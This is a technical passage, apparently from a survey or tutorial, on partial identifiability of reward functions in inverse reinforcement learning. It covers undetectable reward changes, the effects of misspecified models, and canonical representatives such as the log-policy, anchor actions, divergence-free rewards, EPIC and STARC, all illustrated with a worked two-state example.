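For a soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy, the undetectable changes form a linear subspace, so the sum of two undetectable changes is undetectable, and so is any multiple of one. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this for shaping and redistribution together in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The subspace is the same whatever the true reward is, so the equivalence classes are parallel.

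With rewards r(s,a), we can find the subspace by raising the potential h by 1 in one state at a time and writing down the effect on each reward, γ Σ T(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s). In the two-state example this gives two directions:

| Change | r(1,stay) | r(1,move) | r(2,stay) | r(2,move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise h(1) by 1 | −0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Raise h(2) by 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Every undetectable change is a multiple of one row plus a multiple of the other.

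With n states, there are n independent reward changes that the data cannot detect. If some potential h had no effect on any reward, then h(s) would equal γ times the average of h over the next states, for every state and action. The largest absolute value of h would then be at most γ times itself, so h must be zero everywhere because γ is below 1. Cao and colleagues also find that, with k actions, n(k − 1) dimensions are identified and n are not.

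The count is the same if rewards also depend on the next state. Of the n²k unknowns, redistribution accounts for nk(n − 1) undetectable dimensions and shaping for another n, which again leaves n(k − 1). In the two-state example, there are eight unknowns, and removing four dimensions for redistribution and two for shaping leaves two.

The identified quantities are the combinations of rewards that neither direction changes. Two of them are

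a = r(1,move) − 2r(1,stay) + r(2,stay)

b = r(1,move) − r(1,stay) − r(2,stay) + r(2,move)

The observed behaviour gives a = 2.77 and, as we saw earlier, b = 0. (Other pairs of combinations would also work, and the next section discusses how to choose one.) Starting from state 1, moving to state 2 and staying there has a return of r(1,move) + r(2,stay), because the later rewards add up to (0.5 + 0.25 + …) r(2,stay) = r(2,stay). Staying in state 1 forever has a return of 2r(1,stay). The difference between these two returns is a. Shaping changes both returns by −h(1), so it cannot change a.

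### When the expert is perfectly optimal

Suppose instead that the agent always takes the action with the highest return, and that the observer knows this. The agent always moves in state 1 and always stays in state 2. Moving to state 2 and staying there must therefore be better than staying in state 1, so a > 0. Staying in state 2 must also be better than leaving and coming straight back, and comparing the two returns gives a > 2b.

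All reward functions that satisfy these two inequalities fit the data. They fill a four-dimensional region, whereas soft-optimal behaviour narrowed them to a two-dimensional plane. Small changes to any of the four rewards stay inside the region, but large changes can cross its boundary.

The result of Skalse and colleagues for the general problem leads to a recipe for building every compatible reward. Choose any value ψ(s) for each state, then set

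r(s,a) = ψ(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) ψ(s') − c(s,a)

Here c(s,a) is the loss in value from choosing action a instead of an optimal one. It is zero for optimal actions and can be any positive number for the others. The two-state example has two free values and two free losses, which account for all four dimensions.

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the log-odds of the best action over another equal c(s,a)/λ, so the observed probabilities reveal the size of each c(s,a), whereas a perfect expert's behaviour reveals only which of them are zero.

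In Gustafson's terms, the identified part φ_I is now the set of optimal actions in each state, and the likelihood is the same for every reward that gives this set. The posterior is therefore the prior truncated to the region, so rewards outside it get zero probability and those inside keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the four rewards have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 28.5% of the prior probability then lies in the region, and the mean of a rises from 0 in the prior to about 2.1 in the posterior. With a prior standard deviation of 10, the region has the same prior probability but the posterior mean of a is about 21, because the expert's choices reveal the sign of a while its size comes from the prior.

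With a continuous prior, ties between actions have probability zero, so seeing one choice in each state reveals everything this expert's behaviour can reveal about the reward, and more observations add no information.

Ties matter more outside the Bayesian setting. Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time, so any action the expert never takes must be worse. Without this assumption, the compatible rewards would not form equivalence classes, because a reward of zero everywhere would be compatible even with two policies that share no other reward. The assumption makes no difference to the posterior under a continuous prior, which gives such rewards zero probability, but it would matter under a prior that gives some probability to exact indifference.

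An optimal expert may also avoid parts of the environment. If the agent starts in state 2 and always stays there, the observer never sees what it would do in state 1. The behaviour data then barely constrain the rewards in state 1. They can even be very high, as long as r(2,move) is low enough to make moving there suboptimal.

### An unknown temperature or the wrong behaviour model

All the counts for soft-optimal behaviour assume that the analyst knows the temperature λ. Multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the data determine only the ratio r/λ. If λ is unknown, the observed behaviour in the two-state example implies only that a = 2.77λ and b = 0. There are five unknowns and still only two identified numbers, so three dimensions are open. The compatible rewards now fill half of a three-dimensional space, rather than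 a flat subspace that extends in both directions, because a has to be positive.

Skalse and Abate prove that an analyst who assumes the wrong temperature infers a reward that is too large or too small by a constant factor, but still ranks all policies correctly in the same environment. This holds for both soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models, even if the true temperature depends on the reward. The temperature is also the only thing about behaviour that the analyst can get wrong in either model if the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly.

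The Boltzmann-rational model allows much larger departures from its assumptions if the analyst only wants to know which policies are optimal. The agent can follow any rule that gives every action some probability and the optimal actions the highest probability. Soft-optimal agents do not always meet this condition, because they value randomness in their future choices and so may prefer a state in which they expect to choose more randomly.

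In the two-state example, suppose that staying gives a reward of 0 in both states, moving from state 1 to state 2 gives 5.29, and moving back gives −2.42. At a temperature of 1, the soft-optimal agent moves with probability 0.95 in state 1 and stays with probability 0.52 in state 2. But the highest return from state 2 comes from moving back and forth forever. The agent slightly prefers to stay because staying keeps it in state 2, where its choice is almost random and so earns a large entropy bonus. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour would wrongly infer that staying in state 2 is optimal.

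Here the mistake affects the identified part. The analyst would calculate a = 5.89 from these probabilities instead of the true 5.29, and with unlimited data the posterior would concentrate on the wrong value. A transparent parameterization does not prevent this, because it separates the data from the prior within a given model, on the assumption that the model's likelihood is correct.

According to Skalse and Abate, the perfectly optimal model tolerates no misspecification. It treats the expert's chosen actions as exactly the optimal ones, so if the expert chooses actions by any other rule, the model leads to a wrong conclusion for some reward.

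They also consider small errors in the observed policy, which could come from a limited sample or a slightly wrong model. They measure errors in the reward with a distance between 0 and 1 that ignores shaping, redistribution and scale. They prove that no continuous behaviour model can guarantee that a small error in the policy leads to only a small error in the reward. The difficulty arises when an agent is almost indifferent. If we multiply the middle row of the earlier table by 0.01, the agent takes the better action with probability 0.5035. If we then reverse all the signs, the probability is 0.4965. These two rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but the two probabilities differ by only about the standard error from 5,000 choices.

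That result concerns the worst case, and many agents are not close to indifferent. If the true probability is 0.8 and the analyst estimates 0.79, the log-ratio falls only from 1.39 to 1.32. A Bayesian analysis of a nearly indifferent agent would also give a wide posterior for the direction of its preferences, provided the likelihood accounts for the sample size.

### The wrong discount factor or transition model

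Shaping depends on the discount factor γ, so the reward changes that the data cannot detect also depend on γ. Raising h(2) by 1 changes the four rewards by (0, 0.5, −0.5, −1) when γ is 0.5, but by (0, 0.9, −0.1, −1) when γ is 0.9. The only reward changes that are undetectable at both values of γ are those that add the same number to every reward.

To see what goes wrong, we can rewrite shaping with one discount factor in terms of another:

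γ₁h(s') − h(s) = [γ₂h(s') − h(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)h(s')

The part in square brackets has no effect on an agent whose discount factor is γ₂, but the last term does have an effect, because it adds (γ₁ − γ₂)h(s') to the agent's reward for arriving in state s'.

Suppose the agent's discount factor is 0.5 and the analyst believes it is 0.9. The middle-row reward fits the observed behaviour under either value, because it makes the two states equally valuable. The analyst will think that shaping it with γ = 0.9, h(1) = 0 and h(2) = −10 does not affect behaviour. The shaped rewards are 0 for staying in state 1, −7.61 for moving to state 2, 2.39 for staying there and 10 for moving back. With a discount factor of 0.5, this shaping has the same effect as subtracting 4 from the reward for every step that ends in state 2, whether the agent moves there or stays there. The best policy is then to stay in state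 1 and leave state 2, the opposite of what the agent usually does.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If shaping the reward does not change the behaviour a model predicts, and the agent's actions can affect what happens next, then any error in the assumed discount factor can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. This holds whichever discount factor the analyst later uses to judge the policies. If that factor differs from the assumed one, rewards that fit the data equally well can have different optimal policies. If it equals the assumed one, it differs from the agent's, so different true rewards can produce the same behaviour but have different optimal policies.

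A smaller error in γ needs a larger potential to have the same effect. If the analyst assumed γ = 0.51, h(2) would have to be −400 to produce a penalty of 4. A prior that makes such large rewards improbable would also make this outcome improbable, but the protection would come from the prior rather than the data.

Skalse and Abate prove that even a small mistake about the transitions is enough to have similar effects. If rewards can depend on the next state, the clearest danger comes from transitions the analyst believes are impossible. Setting R(1,stay,2) to 1,000 fits the data perfectly if staying never fails. If it actually fails 1% of the time, this adds 10 to the expected reward for choosing to stay in state 1.

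Restricting rewards to r(s,a) removes that danger, but the shaping directions still depend on the transition probabilities. Suppose the analyst thinks moving from state 1 always succeeds, but it succeeds only 90% of the time. Shaping with h(2) = −100 then adds −50 to r(1,move), when −45 would have left the agent's behaviour unchanged. The extra −5 is enough to make staying in state 1 the better choice.

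### Restricting the reward function

An analyst can remove some undetectable directions by assuming that the reward has a simpler form. Suppose it depends only on the state, so that r(1,stay) = r(1,move) = x and r(2,stay) = r(2,move) = y. Shaping changes r(1,stay) by −0.5h(1) and r(1,move) by 0.5h(2) − h(1), so it preserves this form only if h(1) = h(2). The only undetectable change left is adding the same constant to both x and y. The data then determine the difference, y − x = 2.77, which is the top row of the earlier table.

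This restriction is a substantive assumption, and the data can sometimes refute it. A reward that depends only on the state always gives b = 0, so the log-ratios in the two states must be equal. They are equal in the example because both probabilities are 0.8. If the agent stayed in state 2 with probability 0.6 instead, no state-only reward would fit. But when b = 0, the data cannot confirm the assumption, because the rewards in the other two rows fit equally well.

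Restricting the reward to depend only on the state leaves just one constant that behaviour data cannot determine in some environments, but more in others. If an environment alternates between day states and night states whatever the agent does, adding a bonus to every day state does not change behaviour, because the agent cannot make it day more often. The reward then has two undetermined constants, one for day states and one for night states.

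Kang gives a condition that rules out such cases when transitions are deterministic. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them. If every state can follow some other state or itself, and the links connect all the states, then behaviour determines a state-only reward up to one constant. In the two-state example, state 1 can lead to either state, so the two are linked. In the day-and-night environment, no link joins a day state to a night state, so the condition fails.

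If transitions are random, the condition is stricter. It requires that only constant potentials have the same expected value at the next step for every action. Actions can lead to different distributions of next states without meeting this condition, because two different distributions can give a non-constant potential the same average.

Kang uses these conditions to assess adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's transitions from those of a learned policy. The classifier's score is the sum of a reward term and a shaping term, and the reward term is meant to recover the expert's true reward. Kang shows that it does so, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the links connect all states and training reaches its exact optimum. If the reward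 term can also depend on the action, every shaped version of the true reward fits equally well. The method then recovers only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which one could estimate directly from the data.

Another common restriction is to write the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features, such as speed or distance from other cars. This removes every undetectable reward change that the features cannot express, but it may leave others. For example, if all episodes have the same length and one feature is constant, that feature adds the same total to every policy's return, so the data cannot identify its weight.

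### Larger state spaces and limited data

The lists of undetectable changes so far apply to problems with finitely many states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result for soft-optimal behaviour to very general spaces, including continuous ones, in problems with a fixed number of steps. The undetectable changes are again potential shaping, now with a separate potential for each step, and reward changes in situations that have probability zero.

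The paper proves that those situations do not depend on the agent's reward, even though agents with different rewards tend to go to different places. Every soft-optimal policy gives some probability to every available action, so all such policies share the same probability-zero events. The same changes are therefore undetectable whatever the true reward is, which is convenient for a transparent parameterization.

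For rewards built from fixed features, the paper also provides a practical test based on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss that the method minimizes. The Hessian measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. A change in the weights is undetectable exactly when the Hessian is zero in that direction. The reward that such a change adds gives the agent the same expected total whichever action it picks. These directions are the same at every value of the weights, so an analyst can find them before fitting, for instance by computing the Hessian with all the weights set to zero and the agent choosing at random.

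The paper's main results concern how quickly the identified part can be learned. With n observed trajectories, the squared error in the weights, counting each direction in proportion to the Hessian, falls as 1/n, so four times as much data halves the typical error. If the model is correct and transitions are deterministic, the leading term for d features is λd/n, and the paper proves that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees for the quality of the fit improved only as 1/√n, and earlier results on recovering the weights required the expert to visit all states often enough.

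When transitions are random, the error can be larger than λd/n. In that case, maximum likelihood might do better, but its objective can have many local optima. No one yet knows whether any method for random transitions is both statistically optimal and practical to compute.

The 1/n rate also holds if no combination of the features explains the expert's behaviour. The estimate then converges to the weights that fit best, so fast convergence is not evidence that the model is right. The rate also does not apply equally to every direction. In directions where the Hessian is small, the error in the weights can be large even though the weighted error is small. In directions where it is zero, errors do not count towards the weighted error, so they could be any size without affecting the guarantee.

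## Choosing coordinates for the two parts of a reward

Once an analyst knows which reward changes cannot be detected from the data, they need numbers that describe the reward's equivalence class (φ_I) and its position inside that class (φ_N). For soft-optimal behaviour, the policy can serve as φ_I and the value function as φ_N.

### The policy and the value function

In the soft-optimal equations, log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ. Substituting the definition of Q(s,a) and rearranging gives

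r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s')

This formula underlies Cao and colleagues' result that any state values are compatible with the observed policy. To use π and V as coordinates, we need a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and pairs (π, V).

Each reward has exactly one value function and one policy. To see why, suppose two value functions, V and V', both solve the soft-optimal equations for the same reward, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state. The corresponding Q-values differ by at most γD. Kang shows that log Σ exp(Q) never changes by more than the largest change in the Q-values, and the same is true with a temperature. So D ≤ γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be zero. A solution always exists because each update of V multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. The formula recovers the reward from its value function and policy, so two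 different rewards cannot share the same pair.

Now start with a pair: any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any value for each state. Define r by the formula. Then r(s,a) + γ Σ T(s'|s,a) V(s') equals λ log π(a|s) + V(s), and putting this into the equation for the value of a state gives

λ log Σ exp(log π(a|s) + V(s)/λ) = V(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s) = V(s)

because the probabilities add up to 1. The chosen V solves the equations for this reward, and we have just seen that there is only one solution. The soft-optimal policy is then exp((Q − V)/λ), which is the π we started with.

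The probability of an observed trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied by π(a|s) for every action and T(s'|s,a) for every transition. V does not appear in this product, so (π, V) is a transparent parameterization. Cao and colleagues describe the compatible rewards as parameterized by the value function, though they do not use the term "transparent parameterization" and their analysis has no prior. If the analyst does not know the transition probabilities, they become part of φ_I, because the analyst can also learn them from a long enough record of an agent that tries every action.

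In the two-state example, the formula becomes

r(1,stay) = −1.609 + 0.5 V(1)

r(1,move) = −0.223 + V(1) − 0.5 V(2)

r(2,stay) = −0.223 + 0.5 V(2)

r(2,move) = −1.609 + V(2) − 0.5 V(1)

where −1.609 and −0.223 are the logarithms of 0.2 and 0.8. V(1) and V(2) can take any values, whatever the policy is. That changes if the analyst limits the rewards. If every reward must lie between −3 and 3, for example, V(1) has to be between about −2.8 and 6.4, and a different policy would give different limits.

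If the reward can depend on the next state, φ_N must also include the differences between R(s,a,s') and its average r(s,a), because successor redistribution can change them without affecting behaviour.

Besides V, φ_N can be any n numbers that determine V once we know the policy, where n is the number of states. A rule that fixes those n numbers picks one reward from each class, called the canonical representative. Researchers have proposed many such rules.

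### The log-policy

The simplest rule is to set V to zero everywhere, which leaves

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s)

In the two-state example this is (−1.609, −0.223, −0.223, −1.609), in the order (1,stay), (1,move), (2,stay), (2,move). Computing it requires only the policy and the temperature, not the discount factor or the transition probabilities, and the result is always in the right class. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) calls it a pseudo-reward and uses it to compare policies in the environment where the data came from.

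The log-policy is a peculiar description of what the agent wants because it gives every state the same value. An agent with this reward never gains by giving up reward now to reach a better state later. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an early and widely used method, implicitly makes a similar assumption. It in effect takes the probability of an action to be proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward, which is correct only if V is constant.

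There is a counterpart for agents that always choose the best action. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shaping a reward with the value function of a deterministic policy turns the reward into that policy's advantage function, which measures how much better or worse each action is than following the policy. If the policy is optimal, no entry is positive, and the paper calls the result the normal form. For the two-state example, the normal form is (−1.386, 0, 0, −1.386), so each best action has a reward of zero and each worse action has a reward of −1.386, the return lost by taking it instead of the best action.

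*Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the log-policy as a reward for language models, where each action is the choice of the next piece of text. It considers subtracting the log-policy of an earlier checkpoint from that of a model trained on demonstrations, which narrows the range of returns and makes further training more stable. The resulting reward is generally outside the original class, because the checkpoint's log-policy is not a shaping term. It is the V = 0 representative of a different behaviour model, which has a penalty for departing from the checkpoint instead of an entropy bonus.

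### Anchor actions and reference policies

Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. This is the anchor action. If a(s) is the anchor in state s, setting its reward to zero in the formula gives an equation that Kang attributes to Magnac and Thesmar's work of 2002:

V(s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a(s)) V(s') − λ log π(a(s)|s)

It has one solution because it is the ordinary equation for the value of always taking the anchor action when each step earns −λ log π(a(s)|s). With "stay" as the anchor in the two-state example, V(1) = 0.5 V(1) + 1.609, so V(1) = 3.219, and the same calculation gives V(2) = 0.446. The reward is then (0, 2.773, 0, −2.773), which is the bottom row of the table in the first section.

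*Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks. The method estimates the policy, then the Q-value of the anchor, then the other Q-values and the reward. It allows random transitions and rewards that depend on the action. The analyst must know the anchor's reward in every state, though it need not be zero. Geng and colleagues suggest that doing nothing is often a natural anchor, since a firm that does not enter a market usually earns nothing there. They illustrate the method with airlines' decisions about which markets to enter.

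Kang stresses that the anchor is a normalization and does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. No policy could contradict it, whereas a nonzero b would refute the assumption that rewards depend only on the state. For the same reason, the data cannot support the choice of anchor. If we make "move" the anchor instead, the same behaviour gives (−0.924, 0, 0.924, 0), with V(1) = 1.370 and V(2) = 2.295. An agent with the first reward would rather start in state 1, but one with this reward would rather start in state 2. Geng and colleagues prove that their estimator recovers the true reward when the transitions are known, but the proof takes the anchor's reward as given. If an airline that stays out of a market still has to pay for an idle aircraft, setting the anchor to zero causes errors in every other reward that depends on that state's value.

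*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) replaces the single anchor with a reference policy μ, and requires the average reward under μ to equal a chosen number g(s) in each state:

Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s)

Averaging the formula for r(s,a) over μ turns this into

V(s) = g(s) − λ Σ μ(a|s) log π(a|s) + γ Σ μ(a|s) T(s'|s,a) V(s')

where the last sum runs over both actions and next states. V is now the value of following μ when each step earns the first two terms, so it again has exactly one solution and the reward stays in the class. An anchor action is the special case in which μ always takes that action. If μ chooses uniformly and g is zero, the rewards in each state add up to zero, which gives (−0.693, 0.693, 0.693, −0.693) in the two-state example. If μ is the observed policy itself and g is zero, the result is (−1.109, 0.277, 0.277, −1.109).

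These choices are equally easy to compute with unlimited data, but not with limited data, because the analyst has to estimate what follows the actions that μ takes. The paper's error bound contains the square root of the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to the observed π(a|s). In the example, that ratio is 5 for an anchor on "stay", 2.5 for the uniform policy and 1 for the observed policy. The paper's simulations compare its method, GenPQR, with Deep PQR, both using an anchor. With 2,500 trajectories and 40 possible actions, Deep PQR had only about 800 observations of the anchor, compared with about 6,400 when there were 5 actions. Its mean squared error with 40 actions was above 4, while GenPQR's was below 0.5. Some of that difference comes from the estimation method, since GenPQR also learns from the other actions.

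The numbers g(s) can also come from data. Suppose a second data set records states and outcomes but not actions, for people who follow the same policy, and the average outcome of an action equals its reward. The average outcome in each state is then g(s) for μ = π, so g is measured rather than set by convention. Behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and the second data set supplies it, so the whole reward is identified. In Gustafson's terms, g(s) is part of φ_N for the behaviour data alone and part of φ_I for the two data sets together. In the paper's simulation with 20 actions, combining 2,500 trajectories of behaviour with 5,000 trajectories of outcomes gave an error of 0.210, compared with 0.443 for GenPQR with a correct anchor and no outcomes.

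Average rewards are also a convenient choice of φ_N when there is no second data set. An expert may find it hard to say how much a state is worth in total, including an entropy bonus, but may know roughly what it costs a firm to do nothing for a year.

### The divergence-free reward

Anchors and reference policies single out particular actions. Jenner and colleagues propose a rule that does not, based on an analogy with vector calculus. They treat states as points and possible transitions as arrows between them, so a reward function puts a number on each arrow. Potential shaping then corresponds to the gradient of a function h on the states:

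(grad h)(s,a,s') = γh(s') − h(s)

The divergence of a reward at a state is the total reward on the outgoing arrows minus γ times the total on the incoming arrows. In general, each arrow has a positive weight w and each state a positive weight ν:

(div R)(s) = [Σ w R over outgoing transitions − γ Σ w R over incoming transitions] / ν(s)

This definition guarantees that, for any reward R and any potential h,

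Σ w R (grad h) = −Σ ν h (div R)

where the left-hand sum is over transitions and the right-hand sum is over states. If the divergence of R is zero everywhere, the right-hand side is zero for every h. R is then orthogonal to every shaping term, in the same sense that two perpendicular vectors have a dot product of zero. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward splits in exactly one way into a divergence-free reward and a shaping term:

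R = R' + grad h, with div R' = 0

Shaping R changes only the second part, so R' is the same for every reward in a shaping class. We find h by taking the divergence of both sides, which leaves div(grad h) = div R, a set of linear equations with one equation and one unknown per state.

Starting from the log-policy in the two-state example, with all weights equal to 1, the equations are

−1.5 h(1) + h(2) = −0.223

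h(1) − 1.5 h(2) = −1.609

and the solution is h(1) = 1.555 and h(2) = 2.110. Subtracting the gradient of h gives (−0.832, 0.277, 0.832, −0.277). As a check, the outgoing rewards in state 1 add up to −0.555, and half the sum of the incoming rewards, −0.832 and −0.277, is also −0.555. Because the log-policy has V = 0, the two values of h are also the new reward's V(1) and V(2).

The divergence-free reward also has the smallest weighted sum of squares in its class, because shaping terms are orthogonal to it and adding one can only increase the sum. In the example, the sum of squares is 1.54, compared with 5.28 for the log-policy and 15.37 for the anchor on "stay".

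The rule requires the discount factor γ, a list of possible transitions and a choice of weights. If γ is below 1 and every state is on some loop, both R' and h are unique. With a dead end, R' is still unique but h may not be, because a potential of 1 at the final state, γ one step before it, γ² two steps before it and so on can have a gradient of zero.

The choice of weights affects which reward in the class is divergence-free. If we weight each transition in the example by how often the agent makes it in the long run, the divergence-free reward becomes (−1.331, −0.222, 0.333, −0.776). This is still in the class, but moving in state 1 now has a negative reward instead of a positive one. Jenner and colleagues keep the weights explicit rather than setting them all equal and omitting them, partly because "equal" has no natural meaning when states are continuous.

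When transitions are random, removing shaping is not enough, because two rewards that differ only by successor redistribution can have different divergence-free representatives. One remedy is to average each reward over next states and then find the smallest r(s,a) that can be reached by adding expected shaping terms, γ Σ T(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s).

### EPIC and STARC

Other representatives come from attempts to measure how far apart two reward functions are. Such a measure should ignore shaping, and a simple way to ensure this is to convert both rewards to canonical representatives and compare those. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance of this kind called EPIC. Its canonical reward is

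C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

where the analyst chooses a distribution for the states S and S' and one for the action A, and draws all three independently. Shaping with h subtracts h(s) from the reward itself, and also from R(s,A,S'), which has a minus sign in front of it, so h(s) cancels. The terms in h(s') cancel in the same way, and the last term removes what remains. Averaging C(R)(s,A,S') over A and S' gives zero in every state. So EPIC's rule resembles a reference policy with g = 0, except that the next state comes from a distribution the analyst has chosen and not from the environment.

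Gleave and colleagues made this exception deliberately. They wanted a distance that would still be meaningful if the environment changed, so the formula does not use the transition probabilities. It therefore needs a reward for every combination of state, action and next state, including impossible ones. Suppose R in the two-state example equals the log-policy whatever the next state is, and both distributions are uniform. On the four possible transitions, C(R) is (−0.693, 0.693, 0.693, −0.693). Adding 4 to R(1,stay,2), the reward for an event that never happens, changes C(R) to (−1.443, −0.557, 0.443, −0.443). Both results are compatible with the agent's behaviour, but the class no longer has a single representative, because EPIC removes shaping but not redistribution.

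*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out a further problem: EPIC evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values may be inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, which takes next states from the environment's own transitions. According to Jenner and colleagues, DARD still uses some transitions from outside the distribution and can move a reward into a different shaping class. The class can change because DARD's last average depends on the current state, whereas EPIC's is a constant, so the terms DARD adds no longer have the form γh(s') − h(s). DARD therefore can't serve as a coordinate for φ_I.

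Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, require a canonicalization to be linear, to change a reward only by shaping and redistribution, and to give two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways. EPIC and DARD do not qualify. Their main example of one that does is

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V^μ(s) + γV^μ(S')]

where S' follows the environment's transition probabilities and V^μ is the expected return, without an entropy bonus, of a policy μ that the analyst chooses. By the definition of V^μ, the average of c(R) over the actions of μ is zero in each state. This makes it identical to the reference-policy rule with g = 0, although one came from work on comparing rewards and the other from econometrics. With a uniform μ, it gives (−0.693, 0.693, 0.693, −0.693) again, and this time the reward for an impossible transition makes no difference. STARC also allows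 the smallest reward in the class as a representative: for any weighted sum of squares, there is exactly one when both shaping and redistribution are allowed.

The analyst needs the transition probabilities, or at least samples from them, and the result is valid only for the environment they describe. This is the right equivalence class for data on behaviour in a single environment. It also worked better in tests by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues. They compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments and measured how well each distance predicted regret, the loss from optimizing one reward when the other is the true one. With the same norm throughout, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for STARC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC.

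However, estimating the representative from samples can be inaccurate. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimated distance was 1.38 to a random reward and 1.71 to the original with its sign reversed, so the order was still correct. Skalse and colleagues think the inaccuracy probably arises because the calculation sums absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling.

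### What a representative does not tell us

The table collects the representatives for the two-state example. All seven are in the same equivalence class.

| Rule | r(1,stay) | r(1,move) | r(2,stay) | r(2,move) | V(1) | V(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-policy | −1.609 | −0.223 | −0.223 | −1.609 | 0 | 0 |
| Zero average under the observed policy | −1.109 | 0.277 | 0.277 | −1.109 | 1.001 | 1.001 |
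| Zero average over the two actions | −0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.693 | 1.833 | 1.833 |
| Anchor on "stay" | 0 | 2.773 | 0 | −2.773 | 3.219 | 0.446 |
| Anchor on "move" | −0.924 | 0 | 0.924 | 0 | 1.370 | 2.295 |
| Divergence-free, equal weights | −0.832 | 0.277 | 0.832 | −0.277 | 1.555 | 2.110 |
| Divergence-free, weighted by visits | −1.331 | −0.222 | 0.333 | −0.776 | 0.557 | 1.112 |

A representative is a label for its class, much as 1/2 is a label for all the fractions equal to it. The data can identify the class that contains the agent's reward, but not the reward of −0.832 for staying in state 1, which follows from the decision to minimize a sum of squares. The choice of rule even determines which state is better. Three rules favour state 2, one favours state 1, and three make the states equal.

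Using labels is reasonable when the goal is to avoid counting the same class twice. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for agents that must perform well under a set of possible rewards. It replaces each reward in the set with the representative of its shaping class, so each element stands for a behaviourally distinct objective.

A rule that favours natural-looking rewards makes it easier to mistake a label for a finding. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) searches each shaping class for the reward that is easiest to read, for example the one with the smallest average absolute value, which tends to have many zeros. On a 10-by-10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square, Jenner and Gleave disguised the reward with complicated shaping, and their method recovered something close to the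 original. That worked because the original was sparse. In the two-state example, six rewards in the class have two zeros each, including all three rows of the table in the first section. The anchor on "move" gives the smallest total absolute value, but this is no reason to think that the agent gets nothing for moving.

If an analyst has reason to believe that the true reward is sparse, or that doing nothing earns zero reward, that belief is information about φ_N. The analyst can put it in the prior, where readers can see it and disagree with it.

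The choice of representative also affects φ_N. Suppose we describe a reward by its class and by the potential h that separates it from the representative. Changing the rule for choosing the representative shifts the zero point of h, usually by an amount that depends on the policy. With the log-policy as the representative, h(1) is −V(1). With the anchor on "stay", h(1) is 3.219 − V(1) for the observed policy, and another policy would have a different constant in place of 3.219. Both descriptions are transparent, but if h is independent of the policy in one, it generally won't be in the other. As with the HIV survey, the amount of indirect learning about φ_N then depends on the coordinates, even though conclusions about the reward itself do not.

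### Scale when the temperature is unknown

The numbers in the table assume a temperature λ of 1. If the analyst does not know λ, behaviour determines only the ratio r/λ, so the table gives rewards and values in units of λ.

STARC's method of removing scale is useful here. It divides the canonical reward by its norm, a measure of its overall size, which leaves a direction. If we take the square root of the sum of squares as the norm, the divergence-free reward in the two-state example splits into

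norm = 1.240λ

direction = (−0.671, 0.224, 0.671, −0.224)

The observed choices determine the direction and the ratio of the norm to the temperature λ, which together make up φ_I. Because only the ratio is determined, the norm could be 1.24 or 124, depending on λ. The other part, φ_N, contains λ and the value function, which together account for the three unidentified numbers counted earlier.

Skalse and colleagues suggest an alternative norm that is easier to interpret, the expected return of the best policy minus that of the worst. Shaping changes both returns equally, so the norm is the same for every representative, 2.773λ in the example.

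The split fails when the norm is zero, because a completely indifferent agent has no direction of preference. It is unstable when the norm is near zero, because a modest sampling error could reverse the estimated direction, as with the nearly indifferent agent in the previous section.

Most papers on soft-optimal behaviour avoid the problem by setting the temperature to 1, as van der Laan and colleagues do. This does no harm when studying one agent, but it matters when comparing several. If one person's log-odds between two options are twice another's, that person may care twice as much about the difference, or may choose less randomly, with half the temperature. Setting the temperature to 1 for both people assumes the first explanation.

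## Carrying the prior into the new coordinates

Analysts usually state their prior beliefs in terms of rewards, such as that most rewards are small or that a certain action has a reward of about −2. Behaviour reveals the policy π but not the value function V. We therefore need to derive the conditional prior on V given π from the prior on rewards, because with unlimited data this conditional prior becomes the posterior on V.

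### The change-of-variables rule

Suppose each value of the original unknowns θ corresponds to exactly one value of the new unknowns φ. The prior density of φ is then

f(φ) = f(θ(φ)) × |det(∂θ/∂φ)|

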